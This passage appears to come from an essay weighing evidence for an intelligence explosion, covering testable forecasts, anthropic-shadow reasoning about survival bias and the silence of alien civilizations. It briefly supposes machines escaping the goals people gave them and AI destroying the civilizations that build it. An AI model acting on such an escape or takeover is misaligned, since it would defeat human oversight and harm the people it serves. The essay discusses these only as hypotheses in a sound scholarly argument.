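A more useful forecast would state a condition, a result and a time limit. For instance, a proponent might predict that once machines do 95% of the original work of AI research, progress will be at least five times as fast within three years. Forecasters must be able to check the condition without waiting to see whether an explosion follows. Even proponents who expect a sharp threshold with little warning can say what should happen after machines have taken over the work. If machines matched people in every research skill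 and worked for years with plenty of chips, but progress hardly sped up, that would be strong evidence against almost every version of the theory.

Critics can also make their position hard to test. *AI and the doomsday scenario* calls recursive self-improvement "nothing more than fiction" until its supporters explain how a machine could escape the goals, designs, data and hardware that people gave it. This demand for an explanation does not specify what a machine would have to do to change the critic's mind.

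### If an explosion would leave no survivors

Vinge listed human extinction among the possible results of the Singularity. If every explosion killed everyone, everyone who asked Felten's question would live in a world where none had happened, however likely explosions were. Some people conclude that the lack of an explosion is no evidence that explosions are unlikely.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) made a related argument about asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and exploding stars in *Anthropic Shadow*. ("Anthropic" refers to how observers' existence affects what they can observe.) Scientists estimate these risks from how often such disasters happened in the past, but nobody can find a disaster in their own past that would have prevented them from existing. The three researchers argue that the record therefore makes the most destructive kinds of disaster look rarer than they are.

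The philosopher Thomas (2024) disagrees in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. He considers a kind of event that has a 10% chance of permanently ending life on Earth. Life's long survival suggests that such events are rare. But histories with many of these events are less likely to leave anyone to study them, so among the survivors, the true rate is likely to be higher than the record suggests. Thomas argues that the two effects cancel, so the record is a reliable guide to the true rate.

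The chance that exactly *n* such events happen and life survives them all is the chance of *n* events multiplied by 0.9^*n*. For a given *n*, 0.9^*n* is the same whether the events are common or rare, so it gives us no reason to prefer a high rate over a low one. We should therefore draw the same conclusion about the rate as we would if the events were harmless.

*Against Anthropic Shadow* describes an imaginary planet where each catastrophe may permanently turn the sky from blue to green but never kills everyone. People who still see a blue sky could use the same reasoning to argue that their record underestimates the number of catastrophes. Since they would also have existed under a green sky, the supposed bias can't depend on the absence of observers.

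The same reasoning applies to intelligence explosions. Suppose that every explosion is fatal, and that the chance of one happening by now is 90% on each of a hundred planets and 5% on each of another hundred. About 10 populations survive in the first group and 95 in the second. None of the 105 has seen an explosion, but about 90% of them live where explosions are unlikely. The first example gave the same result without assuming any deaths.

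Someone might object that people should not count their own survival as evidence, because they could not have observed anything else. That rule has strange consequences. Suppose a man drinks from one of two unmarked bottles, knowing that one contains a poison that almost always kills within a minute. If he is still alive an hour later, the rule would require him to say that he has no idea which bottle he chose.

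### The silence of other civilizations

The question "why not already?" also applies to the rest of the universe. Nobody has seen any sign of intelligent machines from other civilizations. But if many civilizations build them, and they soon become vastly more capable, some should have had millions of years to spread. They would not need fast spacecraft because, as Vinge noted, the stars are not too far away for a civilization with enough time.

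How much the absence of an explosion proves depends on how many civilizations there have been. Suppose that *n* of them arose near enough and early enough for us to see the results of an explosion, and that each had a chance *q* of producing visible results. The chance that we would see nothing is (1 − *q*)^*n*. If *q* is 0.5, that is about 0.1% for ten civilizations, 50% for one and 100% for none. Nobody knows *n*, so seeing nothing is evidence against the combination of many civilizations and frequent, visible explosions, but we can't tell from it which of the two is wrong.

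Even a low *q* need not mean that explosions are rare. The machines might stay at home, or people might not recognize what the machines had built. And if a civilization 10,000 light-years away began to expand 5,000 years ago, its region of space would still look untouched from Earth. Machines that spread at close to the speed of light would arrive soon after the first light from their expansion, so most observers would see an empty sky until shortly before the machines came.

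Some people suggest that we see no sign of alien civilizations because AI destroys those that build it. But we would still expect to see the machines, unless they also died out or stayed where they were.

A civilization also would not need an intelligence explosion to become visible. Steady growth of 2% a year would be enough, because it would take only centuries, which is almost no time in the history of a galaxy. The lack of visible civilizations therefore needs an explanation even if intelligence explosions are impossible, and it is little help in explaining why an explosion has not happened on Earth.
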